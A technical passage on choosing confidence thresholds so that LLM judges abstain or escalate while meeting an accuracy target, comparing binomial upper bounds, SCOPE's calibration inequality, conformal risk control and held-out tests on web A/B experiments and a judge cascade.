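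Every point on the curve has some sampling error, and an evaluator who looks for a point with high accuracy will tend to find one where the error favours the judge. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time at every level of confidence, so that no threshold can give 90% accuracy. In about 38% of test sets, at least nine of its ten most confident verdicts will be right. Searching the rest of the curve gives more chances to find a point that wrongly suggests 90% accuracy.

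The problem remains when confidence is informative. The lowest threshold that meets the target has an observed accuracy only just above the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it. Jung and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4-turbo, using 500 labelled comparisons to choose the threshold and 1,000 random splits of the data. The accepted verdicts reached a 90% target on new summaries in 47.5% of splits, and an 85% target on Chatbot Arena in 54.4%. Treating the judge's confidence as its probability of being correct did even worse on Chatbot Arena, where a threshold of 0.85 met the 85% target in only 0.1% of splits.

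The standard precaution is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled comparisons, the calibration set, and measure accuracy at that threshold on another, the test set. The test accuracy is then an unbiased estimate because the test verdicts did not influence the choice. If the evaluator adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, the test set has become calibration data and the evaluator needs a new test set. Testing on separate data only reveals a bad threshold after it has been chosen. To make a bad choice less likely, the evaluator has to leave a margin for sampling error when choosing the threshold.

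The evaluator also has to decide whether the accuracy target applies to all accepted verdicts together or to those near the threshold. A 90% target for all of them together can let in verdicts near the threshold that are right only 70% of the time. If a wrong verdict costs five times as much as a human review, and the reviewer is always right, it is cheaper to review any verdict with more than a 20% chance of error. This is Chow's rule, which depends on accuracy at the threshold, whereas the methods below all control an average.

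### Testing from the strictest threshold downwards

Jung and colleagues' method, *Trust or Escalate*, replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound. The evaluator chooses a tolerated error rate α and a probability δ of exceeding it. If n calibration verdicts are at or above a threshold and k of them are wrong, the upper bound is

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

where Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent verdicts with error rate R. A threshold passes if R⁺ is at most α. With α and δ both at 0.10, a threshold that accepts 22 verdicts passes only if none is wrong. One error requires at least 38 verdicts, and two require 52. A threshold that accepts 200 verdicts can have at most 14 errors, an observed rate of 7%.

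The evaluator tests the thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. In this invented example, the calibration set has 500 comparisons.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% | pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% | pass |
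| 0.80 | 280 | 22 | 7.9% | 10.3% | fail |
| 0.75 | 380 | 28 | 7.4% | 9.4% | not tested |

The evaluator stops lowering the threshold at 0.80 and uses 0.85, which accepts 40% of the comparisons. With the point-estimate method, the evaluator would have lowered it to 0.75 or below.

The evaluator needs to start at a threshold that enough calibration verdicts are likely to reach, and to fix it before seeing the labels. Jung and colleagues give 0.999 as an example, but if fewer than 22 calibration verdicts have a confidence that high, the first test fails even when all of them are right, and no verdicts are accepted.

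Jung and colleagues extend the method to a cascade of three judges: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. They calibrate each judge only on the comparisons where the cheaper ones abstained, and give each a third of δ. The error rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it stays within α if each judge's rate does. With δ at 0.10, the cascade met its target in 90.8% of splits on summaries and 91.0% on Chatbot Arena. It accepted 55.7% and 63.2% of comparisons, about as many as GPT-4 alone with the point-estimate method. The cascade differs from that system in having two more judges as well as in using the upper bound.

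Human raters disagreed more on the comparisons that the cascade declined. On Chatbot Arena comparisons with three to five human ratings each, an average of 81.5% of raters chose the majority answer when the cascade declined, and 90.2% when it accepted. The accuracy of the accepted verdicts is therefore measured on an easier set of comparisons than the evaluator started with.

### What the guarantee needs from the curve

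The original theorem for this method does not list as a condition that the error rate must fall steadily as the threshold rises, and its proof never uses this property. Even so, Jung and colleagues remark that the error rate nearly does this, and that this "allows" them to test thresholds in order. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* goes further and describes the guarantee as relying on a monotonicity assumption.

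The proof leaves out a step. It shows that the upper bound holds with probability 1 − δ at any one fixed threshold, then applies the bound to a threshold chosen using the data. The bound may not hold with that probability at the chosen threshold, because searching over many thresholds gives many chances to find one where the bound happens to be too low.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order limits the chance of choosing an unsafe one, meaning one whose true error rate is above α. The evaluator lists the thresholds before seeing any labels, tests them in order, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test. Which threshold that is does not depend on the calibration sample, so the chance that it passes is at most δ. This holds for a curve of any shape, as long as the calibration comparisons are independent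 draws from the population the judge will face.

A near-monotone curve helps the judge accept more verdicts because the test is less likely to stop too early. In the table, the test stopped when the bound failed at 0.80, so the judge accepted only 40% of comparisons. The 100 verdicts between 0.75 and 0.80 contain only six errors, a lower error rate than among the 280 verdicts above them. The bound at 0.75 would therefore have passed, and the judge would have accepted 76% of comparisons.

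An evaluator who wants to search freely over thresholds needs a stricter bound. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) search over pairs of thresholds, one for a judge working from memory and one for the same judge after a web search. They report a conservative version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, δ would shrink from 0.10 to 0.001, and a threshold with no errors would need 66 accepted verdicts instead of 22.

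### Training a score to rank agreements first

In practice, a judge's agreement with humans often fails to rise steadily with its confidence. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* plots GPT-4's agreement with humans against its confidence, on Jung and colleagues' data and on 500 further examples. Agreement did not always rise from one confidence band to the next, whether confidence came from token probability or from simulated annotators.

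The paper's remedy is the trained confidence estimator, a small neural network. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities for the first answer when prompted with different sets of example preferences. With five examples from each of five simulated annotators, there are 5 × (2⁵ − 1) = 155 such sets, so scoring one comparison takes up to 155 runs of the judge.

Training uses pairs of verdicts, one that agreed with the human label and one that did not. The network incurs a loss unless it scores the agreeing verdict higher by at least a margin γ. A large margin forces a clearer separation but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the training procedure adjusts γ as it goes. Each dataset needs about 3,000 separate training examples.

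The next table compares the trained score with simulated annotators in Jung and colleagues' procedure. The target is 85% agreement, δ is 0.10, and success means the accepted verdicts in the test split reached the target. Cascade 1 runs from Llama3-8B through Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-OSS-120B, and cascade 2 runs from Mistral-7B through Llama3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B.

| Cascade and dataset | Simulated annotators: success | Coverage | Trained score: success | Coverage |
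|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 34.1% | 94.8% | 38.4% |
| 1, HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 31.0% | 51.6% | 36.9% |
| 1, Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 51.8% | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| 1, TL;DR | 73.6% | 45.8% | 79.2% | 47.6% |
| 2, AlpacaEval | 72.8% | 52.6% | 82.1% | 54.5% |
| 2, HH-RLHF | 37.0% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 47.2% |
| 2, Chatbot Arena | 74.0% | 84.8% | 77.9% | 85.2% |
| 2, TL;DR | 59.0% | 58.9% | 64.3% | 58.9% |

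The trained score succeeded more often in all eight settings, by 2.5 to 9.3 percentage points, while accepting at least as many verdicts. But its success rate reached the nominal 90% in only two settings.

Non-monotone confidence does not fully explain the shortfall, because when thresholds are tested from strictest to loosest, it should reduce coverage rather than the success rate. Sampling error makes some test splits miss the target, but it cannot explain the result with token probability on HH-RLHF, where neither cascade met the target in any of 1,000 splits while accepting 58.6% and 72.3% of comparisons. Some other condition must have failed there. For example, the thresholds may have been tested in a different order, or the calibration data may not have matched the test data. A better ranking does improve results, but these success rates are not evidence that the original guarantee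 depends on monotonicity.

### SCOPE's calibration inequality

Badshah and colleagues' method, SCOPE, uses a less demanding condition. It gives each accepted calibration verdict a value of −α if it is right and 1 − α if it is wrong, and requires the values to add up to −1 or less:

Σ Sᵢ(Eᵢ − α) ≤ −1

Here Sᵢ is 1 if the threshold accepts verdict i, and Eᵢ is 1 if that verdict is wrong. With α at 0.10, each accepted verdict adds −0.1 if it is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. Accepting 19 right verdicts and one wrong one gives a total of −1.0, which passes. Accepting 18 right and two wrong gives 0, which fails. The limit of −1 leaves room for one new comparison, which can add at most 0.9.

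If a threshold accepts m verdicts, the condition allows αm − 1 errors. At α = 0.1, that is 19 errors in 200 verdicts, while the binomial bound allows 14. SCOPE also takes the most permissive threshold that passes, even if stricter ones fail. In the table of 500 comparisons above, it would choose a threshold of 0.75 or lower and accept at least 76% of them.

The main test used Badshah and colleagues' entropy score. They split 2,000 MT-Bench comparisons in half 1,000 times, with a target error rate of 10%.

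| Judge | Error rate without abstention | Share accepted by SCOPE | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 50.4% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 50.2% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |

The share of verdicts accepted depends heavily on the target error rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 1.8% at a 5% target, 55.6% at 15% and 80.2% at 20%. At the 10% target, a point-estimate threshold accepted only 10.2% of this judge's verdicts, with an error rate of 11.6%. That comparison overstates the benefit of SCOPE's inequality, because the point-estimate method used token probability instead of the entropy score.

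These error rates are averages over the 1,000 splits. Qwen2.5-7B had about 246 accepted verdicts in each test half, so sampling alone gives its error rate a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. Jung and colleagues' guarantee is stronger in this respect because it limits how often a calibration set leads to an unsafe threshold.

A simple case contradicts SCOPE's theorem that the average error rate stays at or below α whatever the quality of the judge. Suppose a judge is wrong on 15% of its verdicts at every level of confidence, and α is 0.10. In about 20% of calibration sets, the ten most confident verdicts will all be right, so the inequality holds and SCOPE accepts some new verdicts, 15% of which will be wrong whichever ones it accepts. The proof wrongly treats the new comparison as interchangeable with the calibration comparisons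 after those have determined the threshold.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains what is missing. The usual theory behind such methods requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. The loss for selective prediction does not behave this way, because rejecting a right verdict removes a value of −α and so raises the total. For a slightly simpler rule than SCOPE's, he proves that the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most

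α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration comparisons and K is the furthest the threshold can move in the ranking when one comparison is left out. With α at 0.10, n at 999 and an average K of 5, the extra term is 0.9 percentage points. K tends to be small when confidence ranks errors well, and can be large when the error rate hovers around α over a long stretch of the curve. For this kind of method, then, a well-behaved curve supports the error bound itself and not just coverage. It probably also explains why SCOPE stayed on target in the experiments.

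### Exchangeability and subgroups

SCOPE also assumes that the calibration and future comparisons are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but a new set of chatbots, a reworded prompt or an updated judge can break it. Badshah and colleagues name distribution shift and strategic behaviour by the models under evaluation as threats to the guarantee.

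A modest shift away from the calibration data may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on Chatbot Arena answers from one group of models and tested it on answers from another. For each of five targets from 70% to 90%, the cascade still met the target in at least 90.7% of runs. At the 85% target, coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. The questions and the kind of rater stayed the same, so the test doesn't cover a shift to a new task.

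Even with perfect exchangeability, the error rate is an average over all accepted comparisons. If a judge accepts 100 chat comparisons with 2 errors and 100 mathematics comparisons with 18, it meets a 10% target overall, but its error rate on the accepted mathematics comparisons is 18%. An evaluator who needs the target to hold for mathematics has to calibrate a threshold on mathematics comparisons alone, with enough labels to pass the test.

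### A held-out test on web experiments

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports how a threshold used by the company Squoosh performed on held-out data. Squoosh's judge, Gemini 3 Flash, uses screenshots of two versions of a web page to predict which one won a real A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to different visitors. The judge votes 16 to 20 times on each pair, and the margin of the vote serves as its confidence.

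The study measures success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters here because the new version of the page won 76% of the tests with a clear winner, so a judge that always chose it would be 76% accurate on those tests. On 330 tests, kappa was 0.141 with no threshold. It rose to 0.294 when the judge answered only if the vote margin was at least 0.6, which covered 49% of the tests. Requiring a unanimous vote gave a kappa of about 0.35 on the runs used for calibration.

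The gain in the earlier data did not carry over when Squoosh fixed the unanimity rule in advance and applied it to 109 tests not used in calibration. The panel was unanimous on 33 of them. On those 33, kappa was −0.100 (95% interval −0.200 to 0), and the judge was right 75.8% of the time, while always choosing the new version would have been right 93.9% of the time.

Dooskin fairly calls the result inconclusive, since only two of the 33 original pages won and the judge missed both. If it had picked one of them correctly, kappa would have been +0.14. The study estimates that a proper test needs about 140 unanimous votes. It did not retest the 0.6 margin that looked best in the earlier data.

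Coverage and consistency did carry over to the new tests, so an evaluator who monitored only those would have seen nothing wrong. The panel was unanimous on 30.3% of the new tests, close to the 27.8% seen in calibration. On all 31 tests where both this run and a separate earlier one were unanimous, they made the same choice.

### Choosing JEV's threshold with about 100 labels

Li and colleagues set a different kind of target when they chose thresholds for passing JEV's doubtful verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. They wanted the combined system to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. For each labelled comparison, let d be 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. A point rule takes the most permissive threshold at which the average of d is at least −0.02. A lower-bound rule instead requires

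d̄ − 1.645 · s/√n ≥ −0.02

where d̄ is the average of d, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of labelled comparisons.

On one set of 100 comparisons, the combined system lost exactly two points at a threshold of 0.90, which passed the point rule. The lower bound of −0.043 failed, so the threshold was raised to 0.95, where the combined system lost nothing.

Li and colleagues compared the rules by repeatedly drawing small calibration sets from 1,850 comparisons and testing the chosen threshold on the rest. The point rule lost more than two points in about 45% of draws, and more labels did not help. The lower-bound rule reduced this to about 5% with 96 labels. Choosing separate thresholds for the two benchmarks in the pool, RewardBench and JudgeBench, reduced it to 0.6%. RewardBench is easier for JEV and made up most of the pool, so a shared threshold tended to be too permissive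 for JudgeBench.

The same problem appeared with a threshold the researchers had fixed before evaluation. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the point rule set the threshold at 0.70 based on 96 comparisons, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. On held-out data, the combined system scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench.

Unlike the binomial test, the lower-bound rule gives only an approximate guarantee. If none of 100 labelled comparisons shows a difference, s and the bound are both zero, even though that result is compatible with a true loss of up to 3 points. The rule also doesn't correct for trying several thresholds.

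Li and colleagues therefore tested the procedure live on two new sets of comparisons, which they chose because JEV is weak on them. They fixed the protocol before running either judge and used 100 labels from each set to choose that set's threshold.

| | PPE (400 held-out pairs) | JudgeBench, Claude answers (170) | Both (570) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.99 | – |
| JEV alone | 78.2% | 70.9% | 76.1% |
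| GPT-6 alone | 88.2% | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| Combined system | 88.2% | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| Passed to GPT-6 | 67.8% | 89.4% | 74.2% |

The combined system had to send GPT-6 74% of the comparisons to match its accuracy, which saved about a quarter of GPT-6's fee. The earlier threshold of 0.90 would have sent 60% and saved 38%, but accuracy would have been 0.5 points lower overall and 1.2 points lower on JudgeBench. On both new sets, the threshold chosen using the labels was stricter than the one that had worked before. Local calibration preserved accuracy here, but it could not make JEV's confidence more informative, so most comparisons went to the more expensive judge.
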